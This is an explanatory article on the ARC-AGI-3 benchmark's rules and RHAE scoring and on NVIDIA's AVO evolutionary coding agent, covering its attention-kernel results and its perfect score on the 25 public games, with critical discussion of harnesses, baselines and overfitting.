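# NVIDIA's AVO agent and its 100% score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3

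## How ARC-AGI-3 works and how it is scored

On 21 August 2026, NVIDIA reported that its agent AVO, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5, scored 100% on the 25 public games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Four weeks earlier, ARC Prize had reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the same model scored 30.16% on different games, with far less supporting software.

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 turn-based puzzle games that test how well an AI system copes with something new. The player gets no rules or stated goal and has to discover both by playing. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that François Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024, released the benchmark in March 2026. Its two predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used static puzzles. The solver studied a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned the first grid of each pair into the second, and applied it to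 a new grid. Those puzzles provided all the evidence at the start, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to gather it move by move, and the score depends on how many moves that takes.

### What the player sees and does

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, calls one picture of this grid a frame. After each move, the game returns a new frame, or a short series of frames if something slides across the board. The board doesn't change between moves, however long the player thinks, so quick reflexes don't help.

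ARC Prize's developer documentation lists seven actions and a reset. The first four correspond loosely to up, down, left and right. The fifth varies by game and may, for instance, rotate a piece or attach one object to another. The sixth clicks a single cell, chosen by its coordinates, and the seventh undoes the previous move. Each game offers its own selection of these actions. With every frame, the player learns which actions are available, but not what they do or, if clicking is available, which of the 4,096 cells respond to a click. After losing, the player can only reset, which normally restarts the current level and not the whole game.

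Every game has at least six levels, and the 25 public games have six to ten each, for a total of 183. The first level is a wordless tutorial, which ARC Prize made so easy that random moves sometimes win it. Later levels add new elements to the old ones. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about another agent that plays these games, describes one in which black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets. The third level adds a second, movable mirror line, and the player must also select which piece to steer. A player who had not understood the mirror by then would have little basis for choosing moves.

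The designers tried to keep out anything a player might know from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning go. They do assume what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or closed, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. ARC Prize also checked that the games were different enough from one another. It considered two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. To prevent players from winning by luck alone, ARC Prize required that a million random moves not beat any level after the tutorial.

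### Three sets of games

ARC Prize divided the games into three sets. The public set has 25 games that anyone can play and study, and ARC Prize's toolkit downloads their source code to the user's machine. The semi-private set has 55 unpublished games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models through their companies' servers. Some leakage is possible because those servers receive the game frames, and ARC Prize requires the companies to retain no data. The fully private set has another 55 unpublished games, which ARC Prize keeps for its prize competition. Only a few trusted partners have access to them.

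ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI" and deliberately unlike the public ones, with little overlap in their mechanics. ARC Prize made them different because the hidden puzzles in its older benchmarks resembled the published ones, so a company could train a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles and do well on the hidden ones without much fresh reasoning. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

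ARC Prize has since contradicted its earlier statement about difficulty. In its testing policy as of November 2026, it describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects a system to score higher on the semi-private set. At least one model's results fit the older statement better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's own software and 7.8% in the official test, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two sets contain different games, so their scores are not interchangeable.

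### From frame to action: what a harness does

A language model takes in text or images and produces text, so it needs a program, called a harness, to connect it to the game. The harness determines what input the model receives, what information is kept from earlier steps, which tools the model can use and how its replies are turned into game actions.

In a typical turn in ARC Prize's harness, the game server sends a frame as 64 rows of 64 numbers, each from 0 to 15, along with the names of the available actions and the state of the game (still running, won or lost). The harness passes this to the model as text, with a short standing instruction that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model reasons for as long as its settings allow, then replies. For example, if it concludes that a small square near the middle of the board might be a button, its reply will contain the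 name of the click action and coordinates such as (32, 32).

The harness then extracts the move from the reply. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* allows either ordinary text that names an available action or a small structured record containing exactly one action. If the record is invalid, the harness prompts the model again. Otherwise it sends the click to the server, which applies it and returns the next frame, and the action count goes up by one. The model's reply carries over to the next turn, so the model can use it to store notes.

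Only the click in that turn counts towards the score. Reasoning, retries and tool calls do not change the state of the game, and ARC Prize does not count them. A harness can therefore let the model do a lot of work before each move. Han and colleagues, for example, let their model enlarge part of the picture, look up any earlier frame and keep two files of notes. A model could also write a small simulation of the game and try out a hundred moves there, and only the moves it then played in the actual game would count.

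A harness also controls the model's memory. Han and colleagues estimate that one frame written out as numbers takes up about 4,000 tokens, the fragments of text a model reads. Fifty frames would therefore fill a context window (the most a model can take in at one time) of 200,000 tokens. A whole game usually takes far more than fifty moves, so the harness has to drop, shorten or store older material. OpenAI found that changing two memory settings tripled a model's score.

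### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC Prize's measure is Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, which it pronounces "ray". RHAE compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number that people needed when they first met the same game. The calculation starts with a single level. If *h* is the human baseline for the level and *a* is the number of actions the agent took to finish it, then

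level score = min(1.15, (*h* / *a*)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. For a level with a human baseline of 20 actions the formula gives these results:

| Agent's actions | (*h* / *a*)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 | 115% |
| 18 | 1.23 | 115% |
| 19 | 1.11 | 111% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.64 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4% |

Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for wasted actions. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the marks instead of the half it would get under a plain ratio, which ARC Prize thought too generous to separate near-human play from much worse play. An agent reaches the cap with about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score. ARC Prize added the cap so that one level with a lucky shortcut could not dominate the result for a game.

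The formula above follows ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, which caps each level's score at 115% after squaring. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, as min(1.15, *h* / *a*)², which would allow a level score of up to 132%. This looks like a misprint, because the paper's text and Han and colleagues both give the range of level scores as 0% to 115%.

The next step combines the levels of one game into a weighted average, in which each level's weight is its number. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the tutorial accounts for under 5% of the game score and the last level for almost 29%. There is a second cap here. If the game has *n* levels and the agent finishes the first *k* of them,

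game score = min( (1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + … + *n*) )

where *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the level scores. The first term is the weighted share of levels that the agent finished. An agent that plays levels 1 to 5 of a six-level game brilliantly and never solves level 6 gets at most 15/21, or 71%. An agent that finishes everything gets at most 100%.

The benchmark score is the unweighted mean of the game scores, so a game with ten levels counts as much as one with six. On the public set, each game is worth four percentage points.

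The two caps together have a consequence that is easy to miss. Take a six-level game and an agent that reaches the 1.15 cap on levels 1 to 5. Those levels have a combined weight of 15 and contribute 15 × 1.15 = 17.25. A full game score needs 21, so level 6 has to contribute only 3.75, and since its weight is 6, a level score of 0.625 will do. The square root of 0.625 is about 0.79, and 1 / 0.79 is about 1.26. The agent can therefore use about 26% more actions than the human baseline on the last level and still score 100 for the game. If the baseline there is 100 actions, 126 are good enough. Early levels are more forgiving still. An agent at the cap on levels 2 to 6 has already collected 23 points, more than it needs, and could take any number of moves over level 1 provided it finished in the end. (Under the misprinted formula the allowance on level 6 would be about 127%, so the position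 of the bracket matters a good deal.)

Under ARC Prize's scoring formula, a score of 100% means that the agent finished every level of every game, because an unfinished level lowers the cap on that game's score. The agent could still have fallen short of median human efficiency on some levels, although ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that a score of 100% means the AI matched or beat it on every level.

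RHAE also cannot rank agents that all reach 100. One could use twice as many actions as another and get the same score. Comparing them requires the raw action totals. Han and colleagues give a human reference of 17,135 actions for the whole public set, or about 94 per level.

### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. It paid them a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI to them. The participants got the same brief instruction as the models, saw which actions were available, and had one attempt at each game, which they had never seen before. Staff asked them to wrap up an attempt after 20 minutes and stopped it after 30. The bonus did not depend on the number of moves, although some players reset a level they had worked out in order to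 solve it more efficiently.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports exactly ten testers per game. The data ARC Prize released for the public games show 10 to 15 plays for every game but one, which has 54. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the players who finished it by the number of actions they took, from fewest to most, and uses the upper median as the baseline. If four or five people finished, the baseline is the third-place player's action count.

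Scoring was stricter until 14 April 2026, the date given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The baseline was the second-best player, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice that no player could have foreseen put the minimum number of moves out of reach. With so tight a baseline, that bad luck could dominate the score. ARC Prize also raised the cap to 1.15 because someone who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one would still have scored below 100%. The organization says the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and AI.

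The ranking includes only players who finished the level, so the baseline for a hard level can depend on very few people. In the public game sp80, two of the 12 players finished the final level. With two finishers, the rule uses the slower one as the baseline.

This also explains why ARC Prize (2026) could announce at the March launch that "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%," although OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. The 100% means that at least two testers solved each game from beginning to end. Individual players solved the whole game in only 145 of the 342 plays in the released data, about 42%. All ten players of the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

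OpenAI made its estimate while explaining its own model's poor results, so it had some reason to prefer a low human figure. Still, 48% seems plausible given a completion rate of 42%, since a player who gets halfway earns partial credit. An agent that scores 100 has done much better than the average tester. It has matched a hypothetical player who never gives up or runs out of time and generally moves at the pace of the median finisher.

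### ARC Prize's launch rules

ARC Prize set up two leaderboards. It tests general-purpose commercial models on the semi-private games for the official one. At launch, every model got the same short instruction and no tools, and ARC Prize banned harnesses built for the benchmark. In September 2026, it began reporting scores under two setups with different memory features.

To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since finishing a level at that point earns only 4% anyway. That is right for the level itself, but an agent stopped on level 2 never gets to try levels 3 to 6, which carry most of the weight, so a slow starter could lose more than that 4%.

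The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public set. ARC Prize wrote in the launch paper that testing a system on these games is "emphatically not a valid measure of progress towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because of two kinds of overfitting. First, a developer who has seen the public games can tune a system to them, knowingly or not. Second, a developer can prepare a system for this type of game in general, by training it on thousands of imitations or by writing useful strategies into the harness. The second kind might help on unseen ARC-AGI-3 games, but ARC Prize objects that the score would then measure how much human intelligence went into the preparation. It compares systems with people who came to the testing centre without any briefing or training.

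ARC Prize released a program that plays the public games by replaying recorded human moves, to show how little a perfect public score requires. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that this program scored 100% on all the public games, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 95.3%, in an entry named "Human Intelligence Harness" and dated 14 April 2026. ARC Prize changed the scoring rule and updated 15 of the public games on the same day, which might explain the difference, though this is a guess. Either score shows that a program can do well on the public games without any ability to learn a new game, but not that any particular agent got its score that way.

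Specially built harnesses belong on the second leaderboard, the community leaderboard. Anyone can submit a system that is general-purpose and reproducible. For ARC-AGI-3, developers test their own systems on the public games and report their own scores. ARC Prize gives each entry a light review but does not normally verify the result. It expected better harnesses to make more tasks automatable, and the most general ideas to move into the models over time. Its precedent was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Outside researchers first prompted GPT-3 to do this, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model.

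## What AVO is and how it was first used to speed up GPU code

NVIDIA built AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) to write faster code for its own chips, and only later connected it to ARC-AGI-3. The name comes from evolutionary search, which improves programs by changing them, scoring the results and building on the best ones. Chen, Ye and colleagues introduced the system in *AVO* (March 2026) and tested it on attention, the central operation of most language models. Experts had already spent months tuning attention code by hand.

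### Evolutionary search over programs

The simplest relative of evolutionary search is hill climbing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the problem of drawing as many links as possible between 50 points without closing any loop of three or four links. A hill climber starts with a random network, adds or removes one link at a time, keeps each change that improves the score, and stops when no single change helps. It can easily end up with a mediocre network, because a much better one may be many changes away.

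Evolutionary search lowers that risk by keeping a pool of candidates, so the search can continue when one of them reaches a dead end. The candidates can be programs that build networks instead of the networks themselves. Many good solutions can be written as short programs, so searching among programs may find them sooner. Random edits usually break a program, so recent systems use a language model to make the changes.

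Chen, Ye and colleagues write *P*ₜ for the pool after *t* rounds. It contains every surviving program *x* together with its score *f*(*x*). One round of the search is then

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Vary(*P*ₜ)

*P*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*P*ₜ, (*x*ₜ₊₁, *f*(*x*ₜ₊₁)))

Vary makes a new program out of the old ones. Update adds it to the pool with its score and may throw out weaker programs. In earlier systems that use a language model, Vary has two parts:

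Vary(*P*) = Generate(Sample(*P*))

Sample is a fixed rule that picks some programs from the pool. Generate is the language model, which takes those programs as input and writes a new one.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that works this way. The software picks two programs from a pool, favouring short ones with high scores, and puts them into a prompt in order of score. The model writes the next version. The software runs it, discards it if it fails and otherwise adds it to the pool. To keep the pool varied, FunSearch divides it into "islands". From time to time it clears the worst half of them and restarts each from a copy of a good program on a surviving island. The model typically wrote about a million programs to reach a result.

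FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, needs only thousands of model samples because it uses stronger models and gives them more context (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). It can also improve whole files of code, whereas FunSearch works on a single function. Both systems follow the same six steps: sample a parent program and some others as inspiration, build a prompt, ask the model for a change, apply the change, run the evaluator, and store the result.

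The model in this loop can't test its change before submitting it, ask for a different parent program, or look up a manual halfway through. Chen, Ye and colleagues describe it as confined to Generate, which slightly simplifies AlphaEvolve. That system can also use a model to write extra instructions for the prompts, or to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. But the surrounding software still decides when to call the model and what to show it.

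### The step AVO changes

AVO replaces both parts of Vary with one agent:

Vary(*P*) = Agent(*P*, *K*, *f*)

The agent can read all the past solutions in *P* and their scores. *K* is a knowledge base, which for the attention work contained programming guides, chip specifications and the source code of existing programs. The agent can also call the scorer *f* at any point, so it can check its work before the final scoring.

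The agent is a general-purpose coding agent that NVIDIA developed internally. It edits files, runs shell commands and looks up documentation. In the March experiment it ran on frontier language models, the most capable ones available. Chen, Ye and colleagues made no changes to it for this task beyond supplying *K* and *f*.

Like NVIDIA's work, *AgentDiscover* (2026) hands more of the search to an agent. It draws the same contrast between search procedures that people fix in advance and an agent that runs the search itself, with a separate program to verify the results.

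One variation step may include a great many of the agent's own actions. Version 33 of the attention program is a good example. The program divided a fixed budget of registers, the chip's fastest storage, among groups of threads with different jobs. Version 32 gave 192 registers to each bundle of threads in one group, 80 in a second group and 48 in a third, a pattern taken from an existing expert program. The step to the next version went roughly as follows:

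1. **Inspect.** The agent measured where the program lost time. The second group was running out of registers and moving values to slower memory, while the first had registers to spare.
2. **Plan.** An earlier change had put the second group's work on the critical path, so any delay there held up everything else. The agent decided to shift registers towards it.
3. **Edit.** It changed the three allowances to 184, 88 and 56. The total budget stayed the same, because the first group has eight bundles of threads and the other two have four each.
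4. **Test.** It called the scorer, which checks the output against a reference and measures the speed.
5. **Diagnose.** If a version gives wrong answers or runs too slowly, the agent looks for the cause and returns to editing.
6. **Commit.** It saved the new version, which was 2.1% faster on one type of attention and about level on the other.

AVO commits a new version only if it passes the correctness checks and its benchmark score equals or exceeds that of the best version committed so far. The scorer gives zero to any program that fails the checks, however fast it is. The agent can try slower or broken versions along the way, as long as it doesn't commit them. Because ties are allowed, it can also commit a reorganisation of the code that brings no gain by itself but prepares for the next one.

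AVO saves each version it accepts, with its score, as a commit in git, the standard tool for recording the history of code. These commits form a single lineage, with no parallel populations or branches. Failed attempts are left out of the lineage but remain in the agent's own record of the search. The agent can return to any earlier version, compare how several versions behave, and combine ideas from them.

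A second component, the supervisor, handles two problems that can arise in long runs. The agent may stall after exhausting its current line of work, or it may cycle through edits that never raise the score. When the supervisor detects either problem, it reviews the whole search so far and suggests several new directions, and the main agent then continues the work. Chen, Ye and colleagues describe these triggers in words, without a threshold such as a number of failed attempts or hours without a commit.

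### Seven days on attention

A program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) is called a kernel. Attention kernels matter commercially because language models run them constantly. For each token in a text, attention compares a query vector with the key vectors of other tokens, turns the comparisons into weights, and uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. In matrix form,

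*O* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values (this *K* has nothing to do with the knowledge base), and *d* is the length of each query or key vector. For a text of 32,768 tokens the table of comparisons has more than a billion entries. FlashAttention, a widely used family of open-source kernels, avoids storing it by working through the keys in blocks and updating the output as it goes.

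Chen, Ye and colleagues compared AVO's kernel with the latest of these, FlashAttention-4, and with the attention kernel in cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed-source library. They ran all three on NVIDIA's B200 chip, with texts of 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. AVO worked for seven days without human intervention, tried more than 500 ways to speed up the kernel, and committed 40 versions. Most of the progress came in jumps between long plateaus, and the first 20 versions brought the largest gains.

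The agent's best single change was to remove a check that slowed the kernel down. As a kernel works through the blocks, it keeps track of the largest comparison score so far, and when it finds a larger one, it has to rescale the output. Version 19 checked whether rescaling was necessary and skipped it if not, but the check made threads wait for one another in every block. Version 20 always multiplied the output, by 1 if there was nothing to rescale. Without the check, the agent could also use a faster method of keeping memory operations in order. Together the two changes made the kernel 8.1% faster on non-causal attention, in which every token can draw on the whole text. On causal attention, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, the gain was 1.6%, because the new code applied only to some of the blocks.

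The finished kernel reached up to 1,668 TFLOPS (trillion arithmetic operations per second). In a post about FlashAttention-4, NVIDIA reports that FlashAttention-4 peaks at 1,605 TFLOPS, or 71% of the chip's theoretical maximum. By the same measure, AVO's kernel would peak at about 74%, so there was not much room for improvement.

On causal attention, AVO's kernel was faster than both rivals at every text length, by 0.4% to 3.5% over cuDNN and by 5.0% to 10.5% over FlashAttention-4. On non-causal attention, it was 1.8% to 2.4% faster than cuDNN on long texts, but on shorter ones the differences from both rivals were within measurement noise. AVO had FlashAttention-4's source code in its knowledge base, so it was improving on expert work it could read. This is common in engineering, but it is easier than starting from nothing.

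The team then asked the agent to adapt its kernel to grouped-query attention, a variant in which several sets of queries share one set of keys and values to save memory. The agent did this in about 30 minutes, with no human guidance on what to change. The adapted kernel was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN and 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on causal attention, and up to 6.0% and 4.5% faster, respectively, on non-causal attention.

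### Do the speed gains hold elsewhere?

AVO had spent a week trying to raise its score on the same benchmark that produced these figures. A kernel could do well on it by fitting its particular text lengths and batch sizes (the number of texts the chip processes at once). The current version of the *AVO* paper, from November 2026, includes a test on 80 combinations of text length, batch size and causal or non-causal attention, 72 of them new.

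Across the 80 combinations, the original kernel was still faster on average, by 3.0% over FlashAttention-4 and 10.0% over cuDNN. It was faster than FlashAttention-4 on 74 combinations and faster than cuDNN on 68. The lead over cuDNN was largest on very long texts in larger batches, where it exceeded 20%. The average lead over FlashAttention-4 is well below the 10.5% in NVIDIA's announcements, while the average lead over cuDNN is well above the advertised 3.5%.

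An outside team, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), also timed the AVO kernels that NVIDIA released. In *JustGoal*, they report that the kernels were on average 18% faster than the best open-source library across ten attention tasks. Both teams found AVO's kernels faster overall, but by different amounts. On one non-causal task with short texts, the outside team measured 699 microseconds for AVO's kernel and 981 for FlashAttention-4, while NVIDIA had found no clear difference at that length. The outside team emptied the chip's cache before every measurement, whereas NVIDIA used FlashAttention-4's own timing script. This could explain some of the discrepancy, but neither team has tested whether it does.

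### Comparison with earlier evolutionary search

A strong model might have found the same kernel improvements using an older kind of search, without AVO's design. Chen, Ye and colleagues therefore compared AVO with three earlier systems, K-Search, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on three other attention tasks. Each system had 11.22 hours per task on one NVIDIA H100 chip. AVO beat K-Search, the strongest of the three, by 33.0%, 38.6% and 22.0%, or about 31% on average.

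AVO had a large lead over other automated systems, but its results against the expert-written reference kernels were mixed. It beat the reference on 60.4% of the test cases for one task but only 10.5% for another.

Chen, Ye and colleagues conclude that the comparison isolates the variation operator as the source of the gains. This seems too strong, because equal time on the same chip doesn't mean equal use of the language model, and AVO also has a supervisor and a knowledge base. The strongest rival, *K-Search* (2026), also isn't a clear example of the old design. It uses the language model to plan the search as well as to write code, so the model already has some of the freedom that AVO's formula describes.

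*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of the idea with better controls. Its agents also work through a long conversation, and each can write and run its own experiments before submitting a program for scoring. The paper compared this system with OpenEvolve and with an otherwise identical version that could not run experiments, on packing items into bins and scheduling jobs on machines. With all three language models tested, the full system produced better programs on average, both on the hidden cases that determined the score and on new ones. It also needed far fewer scored attempts to match the quality of the other two systems' programs, but whether it was cheaper depended on the model and the budget.

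That supports the claim that a model does better when it can test its ideas before committing to them. It doesn't show whether an agent should also choose which past programs to build on, because AgenticEvolve keeps the islands and regular exchanges of older systems. AVO's own results suggest that such exchanges still have some use. In a preliminary study, Chen, Ye and colleagues ran eight AVO lineages that shared their kernels every four hours and eight that worked alone, with the same total computing budget. The best kernel from the sharing group was 4.0% to 12.6% faster, measured by running time, than the best from the isolated runs.

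How much a harness adds can also depend on the model inside it. Chen, Peng and colleagues gave a general coding agent only a goal and some constraints, with no special knowledge or search procedure. Running mainly on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the agent beat the fastest published kernel from a specialised agent on five of nine operations. It clearly lost on the attention operation that AVO had worked on, reaching only 77% of the open-source library's speed. However, the researchers had forbidden it to look at the reference code, whereas AVO had been free to study FlashAttention-4 for a week.

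They tested a harness directly by reconstructing KDA-0.5, another specialised system, and using the same model on both sides of the comparison. When one run had to cover every variant of an operation, the harness made the kernels 1.72 times as fast with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.37 times as fast with Fable 5.1. When each run had to optimise only one variant, Fable 5.1's kernels were about 5% slower with the harness. These figures don't measure AVO, but they suggest that the gain from any harness may not carry over to new models and tasks.

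### What the supervisor and the memory contribute

The November version of the *AVO* paper reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time. Chen, Ye and colleagues ran the complete AVO agent for 24 hours on two tasks, then repeated the runs without the supervisor and again without the knowledge base. Everything else stayed the same, including the model. They measured how long the finished kernels took to run, so lower numbers are better.

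| System | Attention task (microseconds) | Expert-layer task (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Full AVO | 18.39 | 327.16 |
| Without the supervisor | 34.57 | 484.01 |
| Without the knowledge base | 18.84 | 373.69 |

The attention task was grouped-query attention during text generation. The other task came from models that send each token through a few of their many specialised sub-networks, called experts.

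Removing the supervisor slowed the kernels by far the most. The attention kernel took 88% longer to run and the other kernel 48% longer, compared with about 2% and 14% without the knowledge base. Chen, Ye and colleagues found three recurring patterns when the agent got stuck. It fixed one compilation error only to expose another, switched back and forth between a fast version that gave wrong answers and a correct but slower one, or made changes that used too many registers or left parts of the chip idle.

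This is the best evidence that a specific part of AVO matters, and it complicates the comparison with K-Search. On grouped-query attention, AVO's lead over K-Search was 33%, much less than the slowdown from removing the supervisor. The two experiments had different time limits, so their numbers can't be combined exactly, but AVO without a supervisor might well have lost to K-Search. Some of the credit that the formula gives to the agent probably belongs to the supervisor that interrupts it. The ablation covers only two tasks, and the paper gives one running time for each condition with no measure of variation between runs, so a 2% difference could easily be luck, though an 88% difference is unlikely to be.

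The ablation never removes the memory, and it's hard to say exactly what that memory is. In the *AVO* paper, persistent memory means the agent's conversation history, which accumulates its edits, compiler messages, speed measurements and reasoning. NVIDIA's August 2026 post describes memory that also preserves progress "beyond a single model context" and lets the agent resume from the current state without reconstructing the search.

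These two accounts are compatible only if the conversation is shortened or partly stored elsewhere when it grows too long. A week of compiler messages and measurements would almost certainly overflow a context window. The git history would preserve the committed programs and their scores, but not the reasons why hundreds of other attempts had failed. Neither account explains how AVO chooses what to keep or how the agent finds it again. Peng, Lan and colleagues are more explicit about their own system. When a conversation reaches a set fraction of the context window, their agent summarizes its failed approaches, findings and current plan, then continues from that summary, the current program and the latest feedback.

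It's also unclear whether NVIDIA extended the memory between March and August or only described it more fully. In the August post, NVIDIA says the memory may have reduced repeated exploration in AVO's run on the 25 public games, but acknowledges that the run doesn't isolate the memory's effect.

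## AVO's run on the 25 public games

NVIDIA wrote its own interface for AVO to receive frames from ARC-AGI-3 and send moves, following the design of VISTA, the agent that Han and colleagues built at MIT. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public set in 6,624 actions, for a score of 100.00.

### How the games reached the model

The model received each frame as an exact text copy of the 64-by-64 board and never saw an image. NVIDIA listed the available actions without explaining them and did not describe the rules or the goal. In these respects, the model started with much the same information as a model in ARC Prize's own harness.

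VISTA normally shows its model a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, but developers choose how to present the benchmark's games. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out, a harness can use images, grids of symbols, summaries of the objects on the board, lists of what has changed, or some combination. NVIDIA chose the full text grid, which involves very little processing, so the model itself has to work out which cells belong together.

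*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that models fail at these games mainly because rows of numbers hide the layout of the board. On the opening level of the game ls20, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made 200 to 300 moves with a number grid and never reached the goal. With a picture of the same board, it needed 12 to 24. But Banwait ran each version only once, on one level. AVO averaged 36 actions per level over all 25 games with text alone, so the lack of pictures can't be decisive for Opus 5 in a good harness.

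NVIDIA preferred VISTA's way of reasoning about the games, in which the model works directly from the frames, reasons in ordinary language and picks its next move. Another agent, Tycho, can write a program that predicts what each action will do and use it for planning. NVIDIA did not want to add a layer made for ARC games because it was testing AVO as a general-purpose agent.

AVO may still have written programs as it played. It is a coding agent, and NVIDIA doesn't say whether it could write and run code during a game. Opus 5 readily writes code when it has the tools. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a system that gave the same model a text grid and basic command-line tools, and the model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

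### Was it the same agent?

NVIDIA says that it used the same underlying agent as for GPU code, and that only the tools for the new environment and the evaluation changed. AVO kept its persistent memory, its supervisor and its own execution loop, whereas VISTA runs on Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Feedback now came from changes on the board instead of compilers, tests and speed measurements. NVIDIA considers this transfer more important than the score. It argues that in both settings the agent forms a hypothesis, acts, observes the result, updates its view and repeats the process.

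The two tasks are alike at that level of description, but in a game every exploratory move counts against the score. In the GPU work, AVO could try hundreds of changes and throw away the failures, because only the finished kernel mattered. The GPU scorer also measured the speed of every working program, so the supervisor could see whether AVO was making progress. A game shows only the number of levels completed so far. NVIDIA doesn't explain how the supervisor recognised a stall during a game, or how often it stepped in.

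It is also unclear how much of the evolutionary search that gave AVO its name was used in the games. NVIDIA describes nothing in the games that corresponds to the lineage of committed kernels. It probably carried over a coding agent with a memory and a supervisor, but little or none of the search procedure.

The generality of the result depends a good deal on the interface. Han and colleagues used VISTA's design, with little adaptation, on 44 browser games from two other benchmarks and on a set of visual puzzles, and it beat minimal harnesses on all of them. NVIDIA followed that design, which doesn't tie AVO to ARC-AGI-3 in any obvious way.

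But Han and colleagues had tested VISTA on these same 25 games and measured how its components affected the score. A team that follows their design benefits from what they learned, even if it writes all the code itself. NVIDIA says VISTA informed "several elements" of the interface but doesn't list them. VISTA's prompt encourages the model to build a compact description of the game and revise it as it learns more. If AVO's prompt contained something similar, the model had advice on how to approach this kind of game that the human testers didn't have.

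The people who connected AVO to the games also knew the ARC benchmarks well. Two of the five people who wrote NVIDIA's post had published work on them. Yeyin (Eva) Zhu had written a paper on ARC puzzles with three members of the VISTA team, and Jean-Francois Puget had published a model for the 2024 ARC Prize. Han and colleagues cite both works. This is the kind of human preparation that ARC Prize worries about when it interprets scores on the public games, though there is nothing improper about it.

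Even modest adaptations to a benchmark can improve an agent's performance. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) investigates why an agent adapted to ARC-AGI-3 can outperform a general one when both have the relevant information about the environment. The main structural differences are that the adapted agent's software sorts past observations by level and attempt, and that a controller manages the resets. Neither reveals the rules of any game. NVIDIA's "environment-specific tools" could include features like these, but nobody outside the company can tell without the code.

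The run supports the narrower claim that an agent built for GPU code can also play unfamiliar puzzle games once people give it a suitable interface. It doesn't show that the games required AVO. VISTA, running on an ordinary commercial coding agent, had already completed the same 183 levels with the same model when NVIDIA published its result.

### What 6,624 actions amount to

The number of actions is the only published figure that distinguishes AVO from the other agents that score 100 on ARC Prize's scale.

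| Player | Total actions | Actions per level | AVO's total is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 17,135 | 93.6 | 61% |
| VISTA with Opus 5, as cited by NVIDIA | 7,542 | 41.2 | 12% |
| VISTA with Opus 5, October paper | 7,302 | 39.9 | 9% |
| AVO with Opus 5 | 6,624 | 36.2 | – |

AVO used far fewer actions than a perfect score allows. An agent that used fewer actions than people by the same proportion on every level would reach the scoring cap on all of them with about 16,000 actions.

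Neither the total nor the perfect score shows whether AVO beat the human baseline on every level. The total also doesn't show where AVO saved moves. People may have spent most of their extra actions working out the rules, or carrying out clumsy plans once they understood them. A level-by-level record would help separate these explanations, but NVIDIA's written account gives only totals.

The comparison with people has another weakness, which is that the human testers had never seen the games, while Opus 5 may have seen them in training. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026, and ARC Prize released the public games that March. Han and colleagues, who used the same model, say they cannot rule out that its training data included the games. Even if it did, Opus 5 may not have remembered anything useful.

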